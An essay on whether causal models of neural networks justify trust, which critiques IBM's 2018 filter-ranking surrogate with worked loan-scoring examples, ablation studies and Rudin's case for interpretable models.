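# Causal inference as a basis for trusting deep learning models: the arguments and their limits

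## Opaque networks, trust and causal models

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers adjusted during training, and only slightly on rules a programmer wrote. Companies use such networks to translate text, detect malware, read radiology scans and steer vehicles. Causal inference is a set of methods from statistics and computer science for working out what would happen if someone changed one thing in a system and left the rest to run as before. Researchers now apply these methods to networks by changing an input or an internal part, observing the output, and describing the result in a causal model.

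The motive is partly commercial. *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* (Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM Research, presented a causal framework as a way to establish trust in models whose millions of parameters make them hard to understand. But a causal account of a network may be wrong, and even a correct one may not give a customer good reason to rely on the network.

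### Why reading the numbers is not enough

A network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by fixed weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. The weights make up most of the model's parameters. Anyone with the model file can print them all and could, with enough patience, compute the output for a given loan applicant by hand. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that networks are "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense. But people lack an interpretation of the network's formula in terms of its subject matter (applicants, debts, incomes) that would let them grasp how the parts contribute to the output. A network is called opaque because nobody can predict or explain its behaviour by reading its parameters, even though all of them are available.

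Opacity is a practical problem for, say, a bank that buys a credit-scoring network and wants to know which applicants it will score wrongly. The network's weights are a long list of unlabelled numbers, and running it on an applicant produces a score without showing whether that score is right. A test accuracy of 92% doesn't show which 8% of applicants the network got wrong, or whether next year's applicants will resemble those in the test. The developers may not be able to predict its errors much better than the bank can. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as "often difficult to predict, even for developers", and warns of an "evaluation gap" between benchmark results and real-world usefulness or risk.

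The procedure for training a network is public and well understood. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course often program it themselves. The same paper holds that the trained network is still opaque, because nobody can survey all the factors that govern its behaviour. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds a second opacity, in the learning itself, because designers with full access to the process may still not understand how the network learns. The two positions are compatible, since a person can know each step of a procedure without knowing why those steps, on this data, produced this particular function.

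*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) uses Creel's levels of transparency to describe what people don't know about a network. Algorithmic transparency means knowing the general rules by which the model turns inputs into outputs, and structural transparency means knowing how the weights carry out those rules. Trained networks are opaque at both levels. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) argues that opacity is also relative to a person. An explanation that cites parameter values may satisfy an engineer but gives an applicant the wrong kind of fact. So there may be no single explanation that makes a network transparent to everyone who has to rely on it.

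### Trust, trustworthiness and warrant

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the model, because people can trust a model for bad reasons or fail to trust a good one. Both definitions refer to a contract, meaning whatever someone expects the model to do. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the model to that contract if she believes it has this capability and accepts being vulnerable to its decisions, so trust in this sense requires that she sees some risk. The contract needs to be stated because evidence that a model keeps one contract is rarely evidence that it keeps another. A bank, for example, would need different tests to show that a score predicts default and that it does not discriminate by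 race.

Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate unwarranted trust with a polished user interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the two are correlated, but a user whose confidence comes from the interface would be just as confident if somebody secretly made the predictions worse. Their test therefore measures the user's trust, changes the model's real capability (for instance, by handicapping it or replacing it with a perfect predictor), and measures the trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. On this definition, a user's trust in an excellent model can still be unwarranted, in which case it leads to no harm, but only by luck.

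Warranted trust should also match what the system can do, so that users neither overtrust nor mistrust it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) reports that this view is common in the field. Warranted trust is therefore reliance that is caused by, and matches, a model's actual ability to do what is expected of it.

Jacovi and colleagues describe a case that shows what an explanation could add. A model answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than a coin toss. An explanation then reveals that it is right more often about some groups of people than about others. The explanation doesn't make the model more accurate, but it gives the user something the bank could not get from the weights, a way to anticipate whether the answer for a given person is likely to be correct. The user therefore has grounds to rely on the model in some cases and ignore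 it in others.

Several parties have to decide whether to trust a commercial model, and they stand to lose different things:

- The purchaser, such as a bank that licenses a credit model, loses money when applicants with good scores default.
- The internal validator checks the model before colleagues use it. Jacovi and colleagues observe that an expert may vouch for a model without being vulnerable to its decisions, in which case other people's trust in the model runs through their trust in the expert.
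- The regulator is in a similar position towards the public, and may have legal powers to demand an explanation.
- The affected person, here the applicant, risks a refusal or a higher interest rate on a loan she deserves. She often has no say in whether the bank uses the model, and is then exposed to it whether she trusts it or not.

Trust in a model can be warranted by how the model behaves under evaluation or by how it reaches its decisions. Jacovi and colleagues call the second kind intrinsic trust, which they say requires that the user understand the model's true reasoning process and that this process match the user's prior idea of acceptable reasoning. A causal model of a network is an attempt to meet the first requirement, but it does not by itself help with the second. For example, a layperson with no idea how credit decisions should be made gains no intrinsic trust from even a perfect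 account of how a model made one.

### Causal models and three kinds of question

A structural causal model, or SCM, is a set of variables together with a rule for computing each of them. In the notation that Narendra and colleagues use, the rule for a variable Xᵢ is an assignment

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Nᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and Nᵢ for random noise, which may be absent. The sign := matters because an assignment runs one way only. If a bank approves every applicant who scores above 600, then raising a score can turn a refusal into an approval, while overruling a refusal by hand does nothing to the score.

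An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside. Formally, it replaces the variable's usual assignment with the constant x and leaves all other assignments unchanged. Variables downstream of X may change as a result, while those upstream stay the same.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do-notation, sorts questions about such systems into a three-level hierarchy. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) illustrates the hierarchy with examples about aspirin and cigarettes; the questions below are about loans.

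| Level | Expression | Question about a loan decision |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| x) | Among applicants from this postcode, what share does the bank refuse? |
| Intervention | P(y \| do(x)) | If the bank entered this postcode on every application and changed nothing else, what share would it refuse? |
| Counterfactual | P(yₓ \| x′, y′) | This applicant had an income of £28,000 and got a refusal. Would she have got the loan had the form shown £34,000? |

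The last expression is the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was x′ and the outcome was y′. It concerns one case whose outcome is known, whereas an interventional question concerns what a change would do across a population. Pearl's central claim is that, in general, information from a lower level is not enough to answer a question at a higher one. The bank can use a log of past decisions to answer the question about association, but without further assumptions about what causes what, it cannot answer the other two, however long the log is or however the bank analyses it.

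Pearl puts deep learning at the level of association because training fits a function to observed data, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still lists supervised learning there. This judgement concerns what a network can learn about the world from passive data. It does not limit what people can find out about the network, which they possess and can alter. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the two by using different symbols for a feature of the real object and for the number that goes into the algorithm. Whether a higher number in the income field would have changed an applicant's score is a question about the network. People can answer it without knowing how income and default are related, or whether a higher income would make the applicant less likely to default.

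### An input that predicts the output and has no effect on it

A small example shows how much the levels can differ. A network has two binary inputs, A and B. A is 1 if the applicant has a clean repayment record, and B is 1 if she owns her home. The network's output always equals A, and an output of 1 means approval. Each input is 1 for half the applicants, and the two inputs agree in 95% of cases. So 47.5% of applicants have both a clean record and a home, 47.5% have neither, 2.5% have only a clean record, and 2.5% have only a home.

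An analyst who compares approvals with home ownership finds a strong pattern. Of the owners, 0.475/0.5 = 95% get a loan. Of the others, 0.025/0.5 = 5% do. The gap is 0.90, and owning a home looks like the way to get credit. Then the analyst reruns the network with B overwritten. With B = 1 on every form, half the applicants get a loan. With B = 0 on every form, the same half do, and the gap is zero. Written out, with Y for the output, the two calculations differ in a single factor:

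P(Y = 1 | B = 1) = Σₐ P(Y = 1 | A = a, B = 1) · P(A = a | B = 1) = 0.95

P(Y = 1 | do(B = 1)) = Σₐ P(Y = 1 | A = a, B = 1) · P(A = a) = 0.50

Seeing that an applicant owns her home makes it much more likely that she has a clean record, but writing "owner" on her form does not.

The gap in the log therefore depends on the applicants as much as on the network. If the inputs agree in a share p of cases, the gap is 2p − 1. The same network would produce a gap of 0.20 in a town where the inputs agree in only 60% of cases, so a buyer can't assume that the 0.90 gap will hold elsewhere.

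A careful analyst could have avoided this mistake without an intervention by comparing owners and non-owners within each value of A. This works because 5% of applicants are mixed. Janzing and colleagues, at Amazon Research, analyse a harder case, in which the inputs always agree and splitting the log cannot separate their effects. They compute Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides an output among the inputs by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging each one's contribution. The irrelevant input gets a score with an absolute value of one quarter if the calculation fills in a missing input with the values that usually accompany the known one. Its score is zero if the calculation fills in the missing input without regard to the known one, as an intervention would.

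*Null importance* (2026) states the general condition that an input has no causal relevance if the distribution of the output stays the same whatever value the input is set to. Home ownership meets this condition. But the condition only concerns distributions, and an individual applicant may want something stronger. Suppose a different network approves a loan exactly when A and B differ. Setting B to 1 for everybody approves the half with poor records, and setting it to 0 approves the half with clean records. The approval rate is 50% both times, so B counts as irrelevant, even though changing B reverses the decision for every applicant. Detecting this requires asking, for each applicant, whether the decision would have been different if B had been different.

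### The network as its own causal model

Counterfactual questions are usually the hardest to answer. In Pearl's example of a drug trial, nobody can take the patients who received the drug and repeat the trial on them without it. Researchers can, however, rerun a network on the same input without the intervention.

A trained network already has the form of a structural causal model (SCM). Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the values in the hidden layers, and Y is the output. These are structural assignments without noise. Switching off a unit means replacing part of an assignment with the constant zero. The input and the intervention determine the result, and anyone with the model file can compute it. *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues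 (2023), treats language models as SCMs in the same way and extends this to networks with random steps by adding their sources of noise to the graph as extra variables.

McGrath and colleagues remark that studying a network nearly reverses the usual problem of causal analysis. An epidemiologist has meaningful variables, such as smoking and cancer, and must work out how they are connected. A researcher studying a network knows every connection, can intervene as often as she likes and can read all the values at once, but most of the variables have no obvious meaning. The exact causal model of a network is the network itself, so the model is just as opaque. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, but that knowing them does not amount to understanding it.

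The loan example can be built as an actual network to show which questions have exact answers. Let it have two hidden units, C and D:

C := max(0, A + B − 1)

D := max(0, A − B)

Y := C + D

| A | B | Share of applicants | C | D | Output | Output with C set to 0 | Output with D set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 47.5% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
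| 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output equals A in every row. A reader would hardly guess this from the weights, even in a network with only five numbers and two thresholds, because B enters both hidden units with a weight as large as A's. The effect of each component, however, can be found without statistics. Switching off C reverses the decision for the 47.5% of applicants who have a clean record and a home, and for nobody else. Switching off D reverses it for the 2.5% who have a clean record and no home.

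Nobody can print such a table for a network with a billion parameters, so people simplify, for example by replacing the network with a smaller model. The rule "approve home owners" reproduces 95% of this network's decisions, but it wrongly implies that writing "owner" on every form would get every applicant a loan, when only half would get one.

Naming the parts introduces a different kind of approximation. An analyst who compares unit C with the application forms finds that it matches "has a clean record" in 97.5% of cases and "owns a home" in 97.5% as well. The data support both labels equally, but neither is right, because the unit is active only when both are true. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this sort of overreach in research on language models, using refusal (a model's declining a harmful request) as their example. If researchers can predict refusals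 from the values in some layer, they can conclude only that the information is present there. If changing those values changes the rate of refusal, they can claim that effect under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

Joshi and colleagues also regard most counterfactual claims about networks as unverifiable without further supervision, which seems to contradict the point that anyone can rerun a network. The disagreement probably arises from how the claim is worded. One rerun can check "Had unit C been 0, this applicant would have been refused", but nobody can check "Had the network not taken her for a good payer, she would have been refused" without first establishing which values in the network amount to taking her for a good payer.

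The remaining approximation comes from generalising beyond the cases tested, and this is where Asiaee places the uncertainty. Nothing inside the network is random, but a claim about its average behaviour depends on which inputs and interventions the evaluator samples. Switching off unit D changes 2.5% of decisions among these applicants, so the unit looks almost dispensable, but it changes 25% in a population where repayment records and home ownership agree only half the time. Exact results for the values 0 and 1 also do not extend to other values. Suppose a branch office starts to enter a 2 in field B when it does not know whether the applicant owns a home. For an applicant with a poor repayment record, C is then max(0, 0 + 2 − 1) = 1 and D is 0, so the output is 1 and she gets the loan.

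## The case for a causal model, and IBM Research's worked example

The case that Narendra and colleagues made for their causal framework in 2018 has four steps:

1. Deep networks are opaque, and opacity stands in the way of the trust that widespread commercial use requires.
2. To establish trust, people need a principled way to reason about a network, including how a change to one of its parts would change its predictions.
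3. Questions about what a change would do are causal, and a model that describes only correlations cannot answer them.
4. People who want to rely on a network should therefore build a causal model of it and put their questions to that model.

The opening claim persists in *Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024), which begins from the observation that opacity hinders trust, especially in critical applications. But the claim mixes a prediction about what buyers will do with a judgement about what they ought to do. A bank may buy a credit model that it has no good reason to trust, and it may also have good reasons to trust a model it doesn't understand, such as a long record of accurate scores.

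The claim that what-if questions are causal is the most secure part of the argument, since it follows from Pearl's hierarchy. Narendra and colleagues use it to criticize saliency maps, which mark the pixels relevant to an output. They argue that these maps show only a correlation, not what would happen if part of the image were masked. A year later, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) made the same criticism in almost the same words in *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*.

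The earlier steps don't fully support the conclusion. A network is already an exact causal model of itself, so anyone with the model file can find out what a change would do by making it and rerunning the network. Narendra and colleagues give two reasons to build a second model anyway. It can focus on one aspect of the network that people want to reason about, and it is supposed to take less work to query than the network. Their worked example tests both reasons.

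### A stricter version of the argument

Joshi and colleagues make the current case for causal methods, and they ask for something more modest than a causal model of every network. They want anyone who makes a claim about a network's internals to specify three things:

- The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. "How much does unit C matter to loan decisions?" has no estimand until the analyst picks one, such as the change in the approval rate when C is set to zero.
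- The *intervention class* is the set of changes to the network that the claim covers. Setting C to zero, setting it to its average and copying its value from another applicant's run are different interventions, and they may have different effects.
- The *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. The two labels that fitted unit C of the loan network equally well, "has a clean record" and "owns a home", belong to one such class until the analyst runs the network on forms where just one of them is true. That test eliminates both.

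Any practical benefit comes when conditions change. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when a user paraphrases the question, and classifiers of internal activity that fail on new kinds of data. A researcher who has stated the assumptions behind her conclusion knows what to check before deployment and what kind of failure to expect if one is false.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often claims exceed evidence. For each claim, they compared the level of Pearl's hierarchy that the method could support with the level that the wording suggested. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method justified. In 12.4%, the gap was two levels, as when a paper reports a correlation and concludes that the network "encodes" a concept. These figures are rough because a language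 model made the original annotations, people checked 43 of the claims against the papers, and agreement among seven language models on the size of the gap was moderate. The 53.5% figure falls to 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as claims of uniqueness. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the underlying findings are wrong.

Some researchers, including Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2025, think interpretability does not need this apparatus. They would choose a measurable task that stands in for the real goal and keep whatever methods succeed at it. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the stand-in task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would solve that task but fail at the goal. This is a good objection to relying on a single benchmark, but it is weaker against a long series of varied tests, which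 can rule out many such explanations without anyone naming a variable inside the network. Joshi and colleagues concede that extensive robustness testing partly addresses reliability in deployment. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their framework prospectively, by using it to predict which changes in conditions will cause a failure.

### How the IBM team built its model

The IBM example uses convolutional neural networks that classify images. Each convolution layer contains a set of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the layer's input. A filter's response is a larger grid of numbers, with high values where the input matches the filter's pattern. The causal model is meant to predict how switching off a filter affects the network's accuracy.

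Narendra and colleagues take the causal graph from the network's architecture. Each filter is a variable, with an arrow to it from every filter in the previous layer. Analysts in other fields often struggle to establish which variables affect which, but here the network's connections determine this.

The variables have to be single numbers, so the next step compresses each response. The team tried two ways of doing this. One is the Frobenius norm, which squares all the entries of the response M, adds them up and takes the square root:

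‖M‖ = √(Σ m²)

The norm measures how strongly a filter responded, but not where in the image. A two-by-two response with a 3 and a 4 in opposite corners and zeros elsewhere has a norm of 5, as does a response with a single 5 in any position and zeros elsewhere. The other method reduces the norm to one bit, which is 1 if the norm is below μ + σ and 0 otherwise, where μ is the filter's average norm over the dataset and σ measures the norm's spread.

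The model then needs a rule for computing each filter's number from the numbers in the previous layer. A complete table of probabilities is impossible. In VGG19, the largest of the three networks, some filters have 256 parents, and even with one bit per parent the table would need 2²⁵⁶ rows, or about 10⁷⁷. The team fitted a regression for each filter instead:

rⱼⁱ = fⱼⁱ(Rⁱ⁻¹)

Here rⱼⁱ is the number for filter j in layer i, and Rⁱ⁻¹ is the list of numbers for the previous layer. The regressions for the norms are linear.

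A regression fitted only to ordinary runs might capture only how filters vary together, not what happens when someone changes one. Narendra and colleagues therefore added data from interventions, which are the strongest reason to call their model causal. They zeroed a random 10% of the filters in a layer, let the network compute the later layers as usual, and recorded the results.

To predict the effect of an intervention, they apply it to the fitted equations and average the result over the dataset D:

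E[Y | do(X = x)] = (1/|D|) Σᵢ Yᵢ

where Yᵢ is the outcome for image i in the altered causal model. They did this for filters in VGG19, setting one norm at a time to zero. A norm is zero only when every entry in the response is zero, so the intervention corresponds to switching the filter off. The further the surrogate's accuracy fell, the higher the filter's rank. In the first convolution layer, filters 15, 11 and 20 came out as the most important and filters 8, 55 and 10 as the least.

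Narendra and colleagues call this a ranking by "counterfactual importance", but in Pearl's terms it is interventional, because it averages over a dataset. Joshi and colleagues counted mismatches of this kind.

### Accuracy on labels is not fidelity

Before ranking any filters, Narendra and colleagues tested whether the surrogate could classify images in place of the network. They passed CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, through the regression equations alone and compared the predictions with the correct labels. They called the results "reasonable and satisfactory".

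| Network | Surrogate's accuracy | Network's accuracy | Possible agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.902 | 0.91 | 81.2% to 99.2% |
| ResNet32 | 0.727 | 0.924 | 65.1% to 80.3% |
| LeNet5 | 0.830 | 0.706 | 53.6% to 87.6% |

The last column follows from the two accuracies, assuming both refer to the same images, and is not in the IBM paper. Two classifiers with accuracies a and b must both be right on at least a + b − 1 of the images and must disagree on at least |a − b|.

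LeNet5, a small, old design, shows why comparing accuracy is the wrong check. A faithful model of LeNet5 would make the same mistakes and score 0.706. The surrogate scored 0.830, so it gave a different answer on at least 12.4% of the images. It classified images better than the network did, which made it a poor guide to what the network would do. The comparison may be even less informative, because Narendra and colleagues describe no separate images for testing the regressions. If the surrogate was scored on images used to fit it and the network on new ones, the two scores are not comparable.

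Accuracies of 0.902 and 0.91 are close, but VGG19 and its surrogate could still disagree on almost a fifth of the images. An unrelated network trained on CIFAR-10 might also score 0.902, but it wouldn't show which of VGG19's filters matter. Fidelity means agreement with the network. The team could have measured it by counting the images on which the surrogate and VGG19 chose the same class, first with both intact and then with the same filter switched off in each.

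The surrogate for ResNet32 lost almost 20 points, and the graph may be part of the reason. Residual networks have shortcut connections that carry values past one or more layers. If the team followed its stated rule and drew arrows to each layer only from the one immediately before it, the causal model left out some of the real causes.

There is also a puzzle about how the VGG19 surrogate could have scored 0.902. A linear function of a linear function is still linear. With weights W and constants b, two successive layers give

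R² = W₂R¹ + b₂

R³ = W₃R² + b₃ = (W₃W₂)R¹ + (W₃b₂ + b₃)

and the same collapse happens however many layers follow. If the regressions ran in sequence, the whole surrogate was a single linear function of the norms in the first layer. A standard VGG19 has 64 filters there, so the surrogate would have recognised nine photographs in ten from 64 numbers, none of which records where anything is in the picture. That would be astonishing. The score is easier to believe if each regression received the real network's values for the previous layer, but then it shows mainly that the last step is easy to predict once VGG19 has done the rest of the work. Narendra and colleagues compare their procedure to a forward pass through the network, which suggests that the regressions did run in sequence.

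In the one-bit version, the assembled surrogate classified images less accurately than random choice, even though its best regressions, which used random forests (collections of decision trees), predicted the bits correctly 98.7% of the time on average. Narendra and colleagues suspect that a single bit loses too much information, but two other factors probably contributed.

The average makes the regressions look better than they are, because most of the bits are easy to guess. If a filter's norms follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, about 84% of them lie below μ + σ, so a rule that always answers 1 is right 84% of the time. One of the team's three methods, a support vector machine, averaged 84.8%. Errors also accumulate from layer to layer. In a layer of 512 filters, an error rate of 1.3% means about seven wrong bits, which the next layer's regressions take as input.

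Neither point fully explains a score *below* chance, since a surrogate that had lost all information about the image would still get about one in ten right. The coding may be the cause. A strong response is coded as 0, so a procedure that picks the class with the highest value would pick one the network had rejected. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't describe how the team read a class from the bits. Narendra and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the failure, which shows that equations that each fit well can still combine into a useless model.

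### Why not remove the filter?

The ranking of filters is the main product of the IBM study, but the team did not compare it with the effect of removing the same filters from VGG19. The paper does plot the accuracy of all three networks as filters are removed in order of their variance. Those plots bear on whether variance is a sensible measure of importance, not on whether the regressions rank filters correctly. A simple test of the ranking would be to switch off filter 15 in the first layer of VGG19, then filter 8, and see whether the first change reduces accuracy more, as the surrogate predicts.

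In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the estimand is clear enough. It is the fall in VGG19's accuracy on a fixed dataset when one filter's response is zero. The problem is the equivalence class, because a check against labels cannot distinguish this surrogate from any other that scores about 0.90 but ranks the filters differently.

Narendra and colleagues justify the surrogate on the grounds that it saves computation. They build their causal model once, whereas standard ablation, as they describe it, involves removing a component, retraining the network and testing it again. But retraining shows whether a network could learn to manage without the filter. The surrogate is supposed to show how much the existing network depends on the filter, which doesn't require retraining.

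A standard VGG19 has 5,504 convolution filters, and the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so testing every filter takes about 55 million runs of the network. Suppose that training makes 100 passes over 50,000 images, and that each image in each pass takes as much computation as three ordinary runs. Training the network once is then equivalent to 15 million runs, so testing every filter takes less computation than training the network four times. Retraining after each removal would mean training it 5,504 times. The surrogate also requires computation, because the team had to run the network with filters zeroed to get the data for its regressions.

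Direct removal was also an established method by then. In *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017) ranked filters by how much accuracy a network lost without them. Their procedure repeatedly removed the filter whose absence reduced accuracy least, and it worked with or without retraining. Removing 102 of the 256 filters in the second layer of AlexNet, an influential image classifier, lowered accuracy from 57% to about 54%. They also sorted the filters by eye into 30 groups with similar patterns and found that the procedure tended to leave at least one filter in each group.

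That last result gives a better reason for wanting a surrogate. When filters duplicate one another, the effect of removing one depends on which others remain, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. VGG19 has about 15 million pairs of filters, and testing them all would take some 150 billion runs on the test set. A surrogate that needed little compute to predict the effect of removing several filters at once would be useful, and Narendra and colleagues suggest such a use when they propose to predict how well a network will perform after compression.

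Linear regressions are badly suited to it. Take two duplicate filters, P and Q, and a unit that outputs 1 if at least one of them is active. Consider only images that activate both, and zero each filter independently 10% of the time, roughly as the IBM team did. The best linear fit to the resulting data is

output ≈ 0.81 + 0.1P + 0.1Q

| P | Q | How often this occurs | True output | Linear prediction |
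|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 9% | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1 | 9% | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0.81 |

The equation's mean squared error is only 0.008, and it predicts more or less correctly that removing either filter alone does little harm. But it predicts an output of 0.81 with both filters removed, when the true output is 0. Random zeroing removes both filters only once in a hundred runs, so the mean squared error stays low despite this mistake.

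Narendra and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They call the work preliminary, recommend more expressive models than linear ones, and note that they tried only two of the endless possible ways to turn a response into a number. They also say their formulation largely assumes a fixed dataset. That assumption weakens some of the other uses they propose, such as predicting how the network would do on a new task without adjusting it to that task, or with different training settings. Different settings produce different weights, and a causal model of the old weights contains no information about the new ones.

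The fixed dataset also limits what the example can contribute to trust. Narendra and colleagues imagine an end user who asks about the impact of a given filter in a given layer. An engineer who wants to shrink a network might ask that, but a bank is more likely to ask whether a credit model will work on next year's applicants. The bank could not learn that from even a perfect ranking of filters on last year's data. The study did not measure whether the ranking changed anyone's trust in a model, or whether such a change would have been justified.

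### Later work on removing filters

Later researchers kept the causal vocabulary but mostly dropped the surrogate. In *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Debbi (2021) used counterfactual reasoning to measure a filter's importance to a decision. He projected the result onto the image to locate the features that contributed most, and used it to prune less important filters. He drew on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of causation and the related concepts of responsibility and blame, which can account for duplicate components. In the usual definition, a component's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that component alone. In the example above, removing P changes nothing, but once Q is removed, the output depends entirely on P. So k is 1, and each of the two filters has a responsibility of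 one half instead of zero.

*SUNY* (2023) tests separately whether filters are necessary for a prediction and whether they are sufficient for it, a distinction that a single importance score doesn't capture. It tests necessity by setting the filters' weights to zero, which removes them, and sufficiency by keeping those filters and removing the others. For example, if either P or Q alone produces an output of 1, each is sufficient for that output and neither is necessary.

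Debbi (2024), in *CausAdv*, returned to a simpler definition and used it to detect adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The method removes each filter in the last convolution layer in turn and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. A filter counts as causal for that image if the probability falls at all. The method then compares the pattern of falls with that of a typical image from the predicted class.

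In one test on 6,000 unaltered photographs, the correct class was among the five best matches for 4,211, so the method would have treated the other 1,789 as suspicious. It detected every image altered by one attack, the Basic Iterative Method, because none of those images had any causal filters. That is useful for detection but odd as an account of causes, because all information about the image passes through the last convolution layer in the network Debbi used, so the filters there must jointly produce the prediction. The attack probably pushes the predicted probability so close to 1 that removing one filter makes no visible difference. If so, the definition fails for much the same reason as it would for P and Q.

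A recent experiment includes the kind of control that the IBM ranking lacked. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) studied a CIFAR-10 network with 224 filters. For each class, they chose eight filters that responded selectively to it, zeroed them in the network itself, and tested images that the network had classified correctly. Accuracy fell by 38.3 points, compared with 3.6 points when they zeroed eight random filters. They also amplified the filters associated with a different class, which switched the prediction to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters.

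The comparison with random filters matters because almost any damage to a network lowers its accuracy. A ranking is useful only if removing the top-ranked filters lowers accuracy more than removing randomly chosen ones. It clearly did for nine of the ten classes, but for deer the difference was only 4.7 points. The difference also grew with the number of filters removed, from 11.2 points with three to 34.7 with eight. Chouman and colleagues take this to mean that filters work in groups to recognise a class. If so, even an accurate list of the most important single filters leaves out part of how the network recognises that class.

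## Rival grounds for trust: simple models, tested performance and practical usefulness

Instead of waiting for a complete causal account of a network's filters, a bank could buy a model simple enough to read, judge the network by its results, or pay for work on the internals only where that work solves a problem the bank can measure. Each alternative has serious defenders, and none of them thinks trust requires a causal model of the network.

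### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the usual kind of explanation, a second model that imitates the black box. If the second model always agreed with the black box, people could use it instead. An explanation that agrees only 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a judge or loan officer who can't tell which cases those are has no reason to trust the explanation or the black box.

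For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that are interpretable from the start. These have a constrained form, such as a short list of rules or a credit score that cannot fall when income rises.

Rudin also argues that a second model can match the first one's predictions and still misrepresent how it works. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race contributed even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so it may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

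This example supports causal methods at least as much as it supports simple models. ProPublica made the same kind of mistake as an analyst who concludes from a log of loans that owning a home causes people to get credit. Someone with access to COMPAS could have varied its inputs one at a time and rerun it. ProPublica's lack of access is a good argument against using proprietary models in court, but it doesn't count against causal explanation.

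The dilemma is also less general than it looks. In the small loan network with two hidden units, the output always equals A, the applicant's repayment record, provided that every field on the form contains a 0 or a 1. The rule "Approve applicants with a clean record" is therefore simpler than the network and always agrees with it on such forms. Rudin could fairly answer that the bank should replace the network with the rule. But an explanation can also be correct about one aspect of a model without reproducing the rest. "Home ownership has no effect on any decision" is true of the network on the same forms, but nobody could use that sentence to process a loan.

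### Whether a bounded error answers the objection

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) restate Rudin's dilemma, saying that a second model used to explain the first is either unfaithful to it or of unknown faithfulness. A causal surrogate with a measured error is unfaithful by a known amount, and whether that is good enough depends on what kind of bound the evaluator has on the error.

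Suppose a bank's network scores applicants and approves those above 600, and an evaluator has shown that the surrogate's score is never more than 15 points from the network's. If the surrogate gives an applicant 640, the network's score is at least 625, so the network approves her. If the surrogate gives her 610, the network's score could be above or below 600, so the bank has to run the network. Decisions made this way always match the network's. The same method works for what-if questions if the bound also holds after the relevant interventions.

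A bound on the average error is much weaker. If a surrogate agrees with the network on 98% of 10,000 applicants, all 200 disagreements could still fall among the 250 people who have a clean record and no home. The surrogate would then be wrong about 80% of that group. This may not matter to an engineer who wants to shrink the network, but an applicant in that group who asks why the bank refused her would probably get a false explanation, and Rudin's objection applies in full.

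Her argument therefore works against surrogates with good average fidelity when they are used to explain individual decisions, but not against a surrogate with a worst-case bound. This exception helps the causal side less than it seems to, because worst-case bounds are hard to obtain for large networks. The IBM surrogate had no bound on either its average or its worst-case fidelity.

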